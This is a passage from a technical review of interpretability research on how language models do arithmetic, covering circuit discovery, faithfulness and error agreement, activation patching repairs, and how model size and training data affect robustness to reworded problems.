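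Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that differently worded stories converge on a common form inside the model. They built 3,600 simple word problems from 1,200 templates and also used versions with letters instead of numbers. When they copied activity at around layers 13 to 15 from a story whose answer was x − y into one that required 5 + 3, the model's preference shifted from 8 to 2. The effect was nearly as strong when the two stories had quite different wording. Since the story with letters had no numbers to pass on, the copied activity must have carried the operation, which the model then applied to 5 and 3.

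The answer, 2, did not exist in the run that the activity came from, so this result shows that later layers can take an operation from one story and calculate with numbers from another. The repair lacks a result of this kind. The finding doesn't extend to number words, where a model must also assemble 226 from "two hundred twenty-six" before using the number.

On harder word problems, models may fail because of the calculation rather than the wording. On GSM8K, the same study found that models from 1 to 32 billion parameters were better at writing the right expression than at evaluating one without written steps. Across four models, allowing written steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points on the calculation, but by only 17.6 points on writing the expression. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, which is a lot for one pass.

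### Circuits that transfer despite low overlap

An overlap score counts every neuron or connection equally, although a few may have most of the effect on the model's output. Kisako and colleagues therefore measured how circuits function as well as how much they overlap. They extracted circuits made of connections between components, using a version of attribution patching that handles curved relationships better by averaging the slope at several points. Then they ran a circuit found on one task on the inputs of another. They let the circuit's connections work normally and gave all the others the values they would have on a different problem.

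The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that contain the top 2.5% of connections, with the full model's score on the other problem as the zero point:

| Circuit found on | Score on digits | Score on number words | Score on pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in number words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
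| Spelling out a formula | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Naming a category (rose, flower) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The circuits for digits and number words are almost interchangeable. On digits, the word circuit does nearly as well as the digit circuit. Yet their connections overlap only modestly, which suggests that a few shared connections have a large effect. Low overlap, including the 0.145 for English words, is therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

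The digit circuit scores only 0.58 on its own task, though, so a good part of what the model does lies outside it. Circuits unrelated to arithmetic also score above zero. The circuit for naming categories gets 0.34 on digits, so the number-word circuit's 0.52 is only 0.18 higher than the score of an unrelated circuit. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the transfer is also weaker in one direction. The number-word circuit scores 0.26 on digits, compared with 0.41 for the digit circuit.

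Spelling out a formula uses the same numbers and symbols but requires no calculation, so it approximates the lower limit that the study of 13 models lacked. Its circuit scores 0.41 on digits. Some of that score came from connections that spelling doesn't need. When the researchers reduced each Qwen3-8B circuit to the smallest version that reached 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits became much less useful for other tasks.

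Kisako and colleagues designed the study mainly to test whether models process language and arithmetic separately, as people appear to. Some patients with severely impaired grammar can still calculate. Similarly, the models' arithmetic circuits were of little use for choosing pronouns or naming categories, and their language circuits were generally poor at arithmetic.

The division held even when the tasks had a similar structure. In one task, the model had to find which part of a formula such as 6 + 2 × 5 should be calculated first. In the other, it had to find the head word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence such as "many students study". The circuit for each task failed on the other. More surprisingly, the formula circuit was also poor at calculating (0.29 on digits in Llama-3.1-8B), even though a calculation might be expected to begin with finding that part. The researchers suggest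 that models may compute several terms at once instead of working through a formula in order.

If a model uses largely different components to interpret wording and to calculate, a change of wording can disrupt how it interprets a problem without impairing its arithmetic.

### Sums of different lengths

A circuit can also change when the numbers get longer but the format stays the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on additions divided into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group, he scored the importance of each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections, then calculated the rank correlation of the scores between groups. He calls a model's circuit stable if these correlations are high.

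With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for a match, the 64 groups formed about five families. These were sums in which the two numbers are equally long, the first is longer, the second is longer, the lengths differ by one digit, or the second number has a single digit. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, so all the sums have a good deal in common, and close to 1 every group is its own family.

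The families matter because some separate problems with the same answer. Gemma solved 70% of sums with a six-digit number followed by a two-digit one, but only 47% when the shorter number came first. A general rule for addition should handle 431,226 + 68 and 68 + 431,226 equally well. Accuracy also fell from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second number had seven digits. Length alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since Gemma solved 22% of sums of two eight-digit numbers but only 7% of sums of a seven-digit and an eight-digit number.

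Sun reads this as a sign that Gemma lacks a consistent procedure. Gemma may instead have trouble lining up the digits, which is easiest when both numbers have the same length. Frontier models made the same kind of error on much longer sums. Gemma could then add single digits the same way throughout, while the attention heads that match up positions differ from family to family. When the model solves only 7% of a group, its circuit mostly reflects failed attempts, so a comparison with successful groups is hard to interpret.

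An earlier study of the same model makes a stronger claim on narrower evidence. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, argue that Gemma-2-2B switches between algorithms as the numbers change length. They patched its attention heads on the same 64 groups and found three classes:

| Sums | Important attention heads |
|---|---|
| Equally long numbers | Mostly in layers 14 to 17, with some in the middle layers |
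| One number has a single digit | One peak in the early layers and another in the later ones |
| All others | Spread through the network, with many heads from the other two classes |

But Sun, Sun and Shepard patched only attention heads, assuming that MLP layers mainly store facts, whereas GPT-J and Llama do most of their arithmetic in the MLP layers. If Gemma does too, the observed changes were in how the model collects its inputs, and the phrase "algorithmic phase transitions" is too strong. The result would then resemble that of Mamidanna and colleagues: the routes differ from one kind of problem to another, and what happens at the end of them remains unknown.

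### Experiments that would settle the question

The evidence so far best fits a model that processes each format differently and then uses many of the same late neurons. On this account, the model fails on number words mostly because the right numbers and operation don't reach those neurons in a usable form. This explains why inactivity in the digit circuit predicts failure, why copying activity repairs wrong answers, and why cutting off early communication ruins performance on story problems but not on plain instructions. But no single study has tested the whole account on the same problems, and the middle step, the calculation itself, has the weakest support.

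A decisive experiment would start with problems that a model solves when they are written in digits but fails when they are written in number words. The model should answer in digits in both cases, so that a difference in output tokens can't hide a shared calculation. Researchers would then copy activations from the digit run into the failing run, one stage at a time. In Llama-3-8B, the natural place to divide the stages is layer 18, since the operation and the numbers arrive before it and the answer exists after it.

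If supplying only 226, 68 and the subtraction sign makes the failing run produce 158, the model can evidently subtract in that format but failed to deliver the numbers to the calculation. If nothing helps until the transferred activity contains the answer, the words may well lead to a different and weaker procedure. Each transfer would need to be paired with a mismatched problem, such as 431 - 57, and a count of every answer the model gives. The strongest evidence for a shared calculation would be an answer that neither run had produced, as when the answer to 5 + 3 became 2.

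The same experiment should include problems that the model fails in every format, since Naganna and colleagues chose their neurons using only problems the model solved. It should also cover more than one model family, because the shared neurons, the stripped-down network and most of the evidence on layers come from Llama. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models all identified the larger of two numbers with at least 98% accuracy. The four Qwen models used similar circuits built around one or two attention heads, while in Llama and Gemma the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components.

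Finally, the account should predict failures in a format that was not used to develop it. One could use English and Spanish problems to set a threshold for the loading, apply it to another language such as Portuguese, and name the problems that the model will get wrong before running them. The circuit would be worth using only if it predicted failures better than the model's own uncertainty, which is much easier to measure and was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian.

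## Whether circuits account for wrong answers

A circuit proposed to explain a model's arithmetic should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. A pocket calculator matches the model on every problem the model gets right, but it doesn't explain how the model works. If a model answers 168 to 226 - 68 and the circuit, running alone, answers 158, the circuit lacks whatever produced the 168, so it can't predict which changes to a problem will make the model fail.

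Searching for an arithmetic circuit on problems the model solves correctly favours components that push towards the right answer, so the search may leave out components that occasionally push the model towards a wrong one.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues measure how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly, so a different wrong answer doesn't count.

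Their main test is a name-identification task for GPT-2 small. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara". It has to choose between the two names, and it chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows how four circuits did with the rest of the network held at average activity:

| Search method | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
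|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (removes connections one at a time) | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (a refined form of attribution patching) | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (learns which connections to keep) | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. The circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts. The hand-made circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts but misses 85% of the model's errors.

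The objective in all three automated searches was to match the model's whole output, whether or not it was correct, so the objective doesn't explain the gap. Errors were rare in the search data, but this explains only part of the gap. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% and lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a test of Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the search examples were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

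The gap also depends on the task and the type of ablation. Replacing activity outside the hand-made circuit with activity from a prompt containing three different names, rather than with average activity, raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors to 40.6% and lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

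### Errors that are close calls

Models often err when two answers have nearly equal logits. A circuit that shifts every logit slightly will change many of these answers, even if it contains the right mechanism. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had almost the same margin between the top two candidates.

Comparing matched pairs removed the gap between right answers and errors for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers in the matched pairs, compared with 54.9% of the errors. The circuit was unreliable on close calls whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The gap remained on the name task, where the hand-made circuit reproduced 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

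Nikankin and colleagues found that support for the right answer was only slightly weaker on problems Llama-3-8B got wrong than on those it got right, so many arithmetic errors may also be cases where the model narrowly favored a wrong answer. Low error agreement in arithmetic would therefore mean little unless the margins were matched.

### Subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B

The study includes one arithmetic case, subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B with answers from 0 to 99. The model got 944 of 1,000 test problems right and 56 wrong. Zhang and colleagues built circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The average faithfulness across these sizes was 0.995, where 0.999 would be perfect. The paper shows the agreement rates only as curves, without numerical values.

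The near-perfect average is weak evidence that small circuits perform well. It weights each circuit size by the gap between it and the next size, so half the weight falls on circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections. The score would be the same if every circuit with up to 1% of the connections lost a quarter of the model's performance and every circuit with 2% or more lost nothing.

The errors are also too few to give a precise result. If a circuit reproduced half of the 56 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%. Matching margins left only 20 errors, which widens the interval to about 28% to 72%. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the models made only seven errors on it, and left out Gemma and Qwen because they split numbers into digits.

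The claim that arithmetic circuits miss the model's errors is therefore mostly an inference from other tasks. Multiplication, which Llama-3-8B gets wrong more often, would be a better test. It would also help to separate two kinds of disagreement between the circuit and the model, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If the model answers 46 to 83 - 47, a circuit that gives the correct answer, 36, leaves out whatever caused the error, while a circuit that answers 26 makes a different error.

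### What the missing heads do

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the hand-made circuit for the name task. Each of its 26 attention heads works at a particular position, such as the second mention of the repeated name. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position, chosen from 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind also helped, raising error agreement to a median of 29.3%. Simply favouring the repeated name raised it to 20.4%.

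Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. The researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been "snack" instead of, for example, "bone". This corrected the name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit had newly reproduced. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) had already found that the published circuit for this task departs most from the model when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace.

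This matters for robustness because a circuit without these heads would predict that changing the object makes no difference. A circuit for word problems could fail in the same way. Heads that respond to the word "atlases" don't help compute 226 - 68, so a circuit search would probably leave them out. But if they occasionally change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, the circuit needs them to predict what happens when "atlases" is replaced with "maps".

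### Failures after new names or number formats

Han and colleagues start from the failures instead of testing an existing circuit on them. Their 677 pairs of GSM8K problems consist of 341 with new names and 336 with numbers in a new format. The table gives their main results for the instruction-trained versions of three models:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
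| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Repaired by copying activity at one layer | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Repaired by removing one MLP layer | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Repaired by steering | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| Label | Distributed | Localized | Entangled |

The flip rates are shares of all 677 pairs, not just of those whose original problem the model solved. The paper reports 305 flips for Mistral (45.1%) and 195 for Qwen (28.8%). Llama's rate of 33.5% would be 227 flips, but the paper reports 222 in the repair experiments. The rates among solved problems must be higher. If Mistral solved 75% of the originals, it failed on 60% of those after the change.

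Han and colleagues don't report the original accuracy, how often changing a problem turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a rerun of the unchanged problems. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changed answers. But the number of right answers that became wrong doesn't show how far accuracy fell, because some wrong answers may also have become right.

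Some of the rates are surprisingly high. Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format group and then failed on that many after changes such as replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". In GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, new names alone hardly lowered average accuracy. The prompt asked for the final answer after a fixed marker, so some flips may be correct answers that the scoring program missed because the model omitted the marker. The models' full outputs would show how common this was.

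### Three labels for three models

Han and colleagues call a model's failures localized if copying activity at a single layer repairs more than half of them. If copying repairs fewer than 10%, they call the failures distributed when removing attention layers repairs more of them than removing MLP layers, and entangled when removing MLP layers repairs more. Each label applies to only one model, so the study can't separate the type of failure from that model's other peculiarities. Llama, for example, splits numbers into tokens differently from the other two models.

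The distinction between distributed and entangled also rests on small differences. Removing an attention layer repaired 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, while removing an MLP layer repaired 21. In Qwen, the counts were 24 and 29. Differences of five or six problems could easily be due to chance.

Removing a single layer's attention or MLP output also repaired up to nearly half of the failures in Mistral and Qwen, which contradicts the idea that they can't be repaired at any single place. However, the researchers tried every layer and counted a failure as repaired if any removal worked. In Mistral, removing attention worked at an average of 1.13 of the 32 layers, or about 3.5% of attempts. Random disturbances of the same size might work as often when the wrong answer only narrowly beat the right one, and the paper doesn't include them as a control.

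Distributed computation does not easily explain Qwen's result of 0 out of 60. Han and colleagues copied the activity at the positions where the two prompts diverge. If these positions cover the whole change and line up correctly, copying at the lowest layers amounts to giving the model the original problem, which it solved. That should repair nearly all failures in any model, however widely it spreads the later computation. The result suggests that the copied activity missed part of the change or went to the wrong positions. When "$5" becomes "5 dollars", the number and the currency swap places, so the prompts are hard to match token by token.

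Failure to repair a model at one layer is thus weak evidence that its computation is distributed. A better test would first confirm that copying all activity at the lowest layer restores the right answer, then copy activity at two or more higher layers at once. If those layers carry the same error in parallel, restoring them together should correct the answer even though restoring any one alone does not.

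Han and colleagues also tried repairs that don't use the solved version of each problem. Steering, which adds the average difference between a model's activity on original and changed problems, repaired 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Retraining a few layers gave similar results (11.3%, 7.2% and 4.9%). The researchers take this order as confirming their labels. Llama's lead over Mistral is unlikely to be chance, but chance alone would produce a lead as large as Llama's over Qwen about 9% of the time. Although Llama's failures are supposedly localized, each method left almost nine-tenths of them uncorrected.

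Another of their measures is the share of layers at which the model's predictions for the two versions grow further apart, counted from the first layer at which they differ. A randomly chosen pair whose answer flips scores higher than a randomly chosen stable pair 68% of the time in Mistral, 59% in Llama and 56% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. Computing the measure requires running both versions, and by then one can compare the answers directly, so it can't be used to forecast flips.

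### Why single sums are easier to repair

Naganna and colleagues repaired far more failures in Llama-3-8B than Han and colleagues did, but they copied different activity into a much simpler task:

| | Naganna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Llama-3-8B | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
| What the model writes | One token | A full solution |
| Where the copied activity goes | The answer position | Positions where the prompts diverge |
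| Layers changed at once | All from 16 to 31 | One |
| Failures repaired | Over 97% in addition and subtraction | 43 of 60 |

The copied activity may already contain the answer to a single sum. In a word problem, it restores the model's reading of a name or a number, but the model can still make mistakes in choosing the steps, writing them out or doing each calculation.

Repairs succeeded more often when they supplied more of the solution. Steering supplies only an average over many problems and succeeded on 12% of Llama's failures. Copying from the solved version supplies information about the particular problem and succeeded on 72%. Copying late activity at the answer position may supply the result itself, and it succeeded on more than 97%. The studies differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled comparison. Using Han and colleagues' method on single sums would show how much of the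 difference comes from the task.

### Circuits that change with the problem

A circuit averaged over many problems may describe none of them well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With whole MLP layers and attention heads as the units, a median of 88.6% of the units in each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. With single neurons as the units, circuits were specific to their tasks, but the recurring share fell to 3.9%.

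If models add by combining partial rules, the share of recurring neurons should be low, since different problems use different rules. This also suggests that an average circuit might miss errors, because the neurons that contribute to a wrong answer on one problem may matter on few others and so rank low in the average.

The search method affects the circuit even more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another common method and found that the two circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 for whole components and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average for whole components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) redrew their data 100 times and also varied the wording and the search settings, and the resulting circuits often differed widely. A component's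 importance varied from prompt to prompt even when they measured it exactly, so better approximations alone won't make circuits stable.

The wording of the prompts also affects which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found two groups of sentence templates for which GPT-2 small's circuits had almost no overlap, although every sentence tested subject-verb agreement. They also warn against reading too much into very bad faithfulness scores on single examples. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the model's, so if the circuit's effect is 0.05 and the model's is 0.01, the score is 5 instead of 1, even though the effects differ by only 0.04. A wrong answer that scored only slightly above the right one can therefore produce a very bad faithfulness score without any serious fault in the circuit.

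However, different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different but worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that the network has several interchangeable routes and that small differences in the data determine which one the circuit search keeps. They compared circuits mainly by accuracy on a task that the larger models almost always get right, so circuits that are interchangeable on right answers could still differ on wrong ones.

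Testing a circuit on another version of the task is therefore more informative than measuring overlap. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of task variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Of the five arithmetic pairs, all in Llama-3.1-8B, three transferred both ways, a larger share than among all 136 pairs, and two transferred one way.

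Rai and colleagues also found that a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, whereas a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit found on a mixture of solved and failed addition problems could similarly combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose sorting examples by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. Sorting arithmetic problems this way would show whether the failures form a separate group.

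### Backup components and counterweights

Even when a circuit is stable, ablation can understate a component's importance because other components compensate. In the name task, researchers removed the heads that copy the right name and saw other heads take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in many models, though it was partial and noisy. *The Hydra Effect* calls this compensation puzzling, because a model never loses a layer in normal use.

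Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that doesn't require components to switch on. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. Within the normal range of activity, most followed a straight line:

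contribution = own part + γ × λ.

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. Each component has a fixed slope γ. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found that 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope, and they call these 52 counterweights because they oppose the core signal.

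Suppose a counterweight's contribution is 0.5 minus 1.5 times the core signal. With a normal signal of 1, it contributes −1.0, and with the signal ablated, it contributes 0.5. The component would seem to have added 1.5 units of help after the ablation, although it had only stopped opposing the signal. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The study doesn't cover arithmetic.

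Han and colleagues conclude that a component contributed to a failure if removing it restores the right answer. Counterweights would also complicate this test. If a component pushes against the right answer on every problem, removing it would restore the right answer whenever the model was only narrowly wrong, even if the new name or number format had no effect on that component.

Redundancy also affects the search for a circuit, which may discard a component if another can do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that the standard methods it examined don't fully recover such pairs of components, and proposes patching in both directions. A circuit with only one member of a pair could still reproduce the right answers. But if the missing member sometimes responds differently to a change of wording, the circuit would not account for the resulting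 errors.

Some circuits have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers searched the remaining connections and found almost nothing that could do the task, though they note that the search could have missed a larger, more diffuse backup. The same check would be useful on an arithmetic circuit, especially if the test included problems the model gets wrong. If a second search found another circuit that reproduced those errors, the first would be only part of the explanation.

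## Separating the effect of model size from that of training data

Larger models tend to handle changes to an arithmetic problem better. But they usually also train on more, newer and cleaner text, and undergo different post-training. Comparing a small released model with a large one therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of training data and post-training. Even the study of digit circuits in 13 base models, which avoided differences in post-training, included six model families with different training data.

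Separating the effects of model size and training data matters because nearly all the mechanistic evidence comes from small models. Circuits found in an 8-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to much larger models if robustness depends mainly on the number of parameters. If robustness instead depends mainly on the training text, a small model trained on the right text should be robust too.

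### Five slopes across 13 models

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, measured how robustness changes with model size. They gave 13 models grade-school problems from GSM8K and the first steps of a solution, which the models had to finish. The steps were either correct or corrupted in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each. A model's score is its accuracy after corrupted steps divided by its accuracy after correct ones. For example, Gemma 3 4B solved 95% of the problems after correct steps and 39% after a wrong calculation, so its score for that corruption is 0.41.

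For each kind of corruption, they fitted a line:

score = intercept + slope × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

| Corruption | Example | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 0.194 |
| Changed unit | Seconds in place of minutes | 0.065 |
| Skipped steps | A jump to "Therefore, the answer is" | 0.031 |
| False claim | The problem's author "thinks" that 14 − 12 = 4 | 0.026 |
| Extra steps | True but irrelevant remarks | 0.006 |

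A slope of 0.194 means the score rises by 0.194 with each tenfold increase in model size. With the intercept of 0.415, the line gives a score of 0.61 at 10 billion parameters and 0.80 at 100 billion. At 2 trillion it gives 1.06, although the paper caps scores at 1.

The model sizes are uncertain. Aravindan and Kejriwal had to estimate the sizes of the five closed models among the 13. They put GPT-4o-mini at about 8 billion parameters and the other four at 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion. Four of the eight open models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek v3.2, for instance, has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. For wrong calculations, a line through the eight open models has a slope of about 0.24 when all parameters are counted and about 0.59 when only those in use are.

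The slope of 0.006 for extra steps doesn't show that size is irrelevant to ignoring distractions. In the paper's example, the text with the extra remarks also contains the complete solution, so the model only has to copy the answer. Nearly all the models scored close to 1, so larger ones could score only slightly higher.

Models of the same size can also differ widely. After a false claim, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.81 and the newer Ministral 8B scored 0.98. By the fitted slope of 0.026, a gap of 0.17 would correspond to a model more than a million times larger. Something other than size must have caused the difference, probably training.

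A little algebra shows why the slopes can't settle the matter. Suppose that robustness depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

robustness = a + b log₁₀ N + c log₁₀ D.

If log₁₀ D rises by d whenever N grows tenfold, a plot of robustness against size has the slope b + cd. With d = 1, a slope of 0.194 could come entirely from size (b = 0.194, c = 0) or entirely from data (b = 0, c = 0.194). Among these 13 models, the larger ones recover from a wrong calculation more often, but a developer can't use the slopes to predict what would happen if a model grew and its training stayed the same. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they did not isolate the training method.

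### Designs that can separate them

| Design | What stays fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different sizes | The text and the number of tokens | Large models may get too little training for their size |
| Same size, altered data | The network | The result may not hold at other sizes |
| Checkpoints of one run | The network and the source of the text | Later checkpoints also differ in learning rate |
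| Size-by-data grid | Everything except size and data | Every combination needs several training runs |

Training models of different sizes on the "same data" can mean giving them all the same number of tokens or increasing that number with model size. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, while *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports budgets from 1.22 billion to 160.37 billion tokens for the Delphi family. A fixed budget isolates the number of parameters but leaves larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. A budget that grows with size avoids this but also changes the data.

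Comparing checkpoints from one training run shows the effect of more training while model size stays fixed. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristic neurons accumulated steadily. In OLMo-2-7B, *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* found that the geometry of numbers, months and hours reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens. The ability to step through them, as in "three months after March", took 84 or 630 billion tokens, depending on the domain. The model gained this ability without any increase in parameters.

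### A grid with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers train models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on two collections of text of the same length. One is ordinary web text, and the other contains many more sums written in words. They then measure what share of the problems that a model solves in digits it also solves in number words. All the figures here are invented:

| | Ordinary text | More sums in words |
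|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 40% | 50% |
| 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |

On ordinary text, the larger model gains 10 points. For the small model, the better text also adds 10 points. But the two changes together add 40 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. This surplus is the interaction:

80 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 20 points.

If a company released only the small model trained on ordinary text and the large one trained on the better text, outsiders would see a rise from 40% to 80%. They would see the same rise if it came entirely from size or entirely from the training text. To distinguish these possibilities, they would also need the results for the small model trained on the better text and the large one trained on ordinary text.

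An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. If the four cells were 50%, 80%, 80% and 94%, the interaction would be −16 percentage points. On the odds scale, there would be almost none, because each change would multiply the odds of success by about four whether or not the other change had been made.

Repeated runs are necessary because two models can differ through their random seeds alone. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points and each cell has three runs, the interaction has a standard error of 2 × 5/√3 = 5.8 points. That is small enough to distinguish an interaction of 20 points from noise, but not one of 5.

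*DataDecide* (2025) publicly released models trained on each of 25 text collections, at several sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. In about 80% of comparisons between two collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. The other 20% could be due to interactions between size and data, or to noise. The reported benchmarks test knowledge, common sense and programming, but not altered arithmetic problems.

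### More parameters on the same sums

Extra parameters have helped less than one might expect in small networks trained on the same arithmetic. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that models of 20 and 100 million parameters trained on addition learned the digits of the answer in the same order, starting with the highest place. A pretrained Pythia-1B, which solved none of the four-number sums before fine-tuning, also learned the highest places first.

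*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) trained models on multi-step additions and subtractions that they had to solve without writing steps. Going from 12 to 24 layers didn't improve the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. Among pretrained GPT-2 models, the medium size did better than the smallest (124 million parameters), but larger sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, brought no further gains. The models remained weak on problems in which nearly all the variables were subtracted.

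Larger models can even generalize worse. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained very small networks to add and subtract but withheld the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A network with 1,460 parameters solved these problems in all 40 attempts. Networks with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters never solved them, although they got 98% of additions and subtractions right overall. A network too small to store the answers may have to find a rule. But the test had only four problems, and ten attempts at each are not 40 independent tests.

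The best same-data comparison comes from the models that *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* trained without special help. Each was trained on 300 million tokens, 2% of them in addition problems. Accuracy on sums absent from the training data, averaged over training, was 18.4% at 53 million parameters, 29.1% at 190 million and 24.4% at 505 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each size, so a poor setting is unlikely to explain why the largest model did worse than the middle one. With so little text, the largest model had far fewer tokens per parameter to learn from.

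These experiments go no further than testing models on new numbers. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show whether size matters more in larger models.

### The same network with altered text

Fu and colleagues kept the size fixed and altered the text. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, each time removing a different kind of information about numbers. Every whole number from 0 to 999 was a single token. They then trained a linear probe to read a number's last digit from its embedding. The score corrects for guessing:

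score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10).

A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Cut into windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
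| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | Chance |

The original score of 85.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%, and 28.8 to about 36%. In the swapped version, a passage keeps its words but takes a run of numbers from another document, so a text about the 12 months of the year might mention 37 months. The numbers still form realistic sequences but no longer fit the words. In the resampled version, each number is drawn independently at random, which preserves only how common each number is.

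A model evidently learns about last digits from several sources. The words around a number are one source, since the score was still 45.0 when no number could interact with another. Nearby numbers are another, since allowing eight of them to interact brought the score most of the way back to the original.

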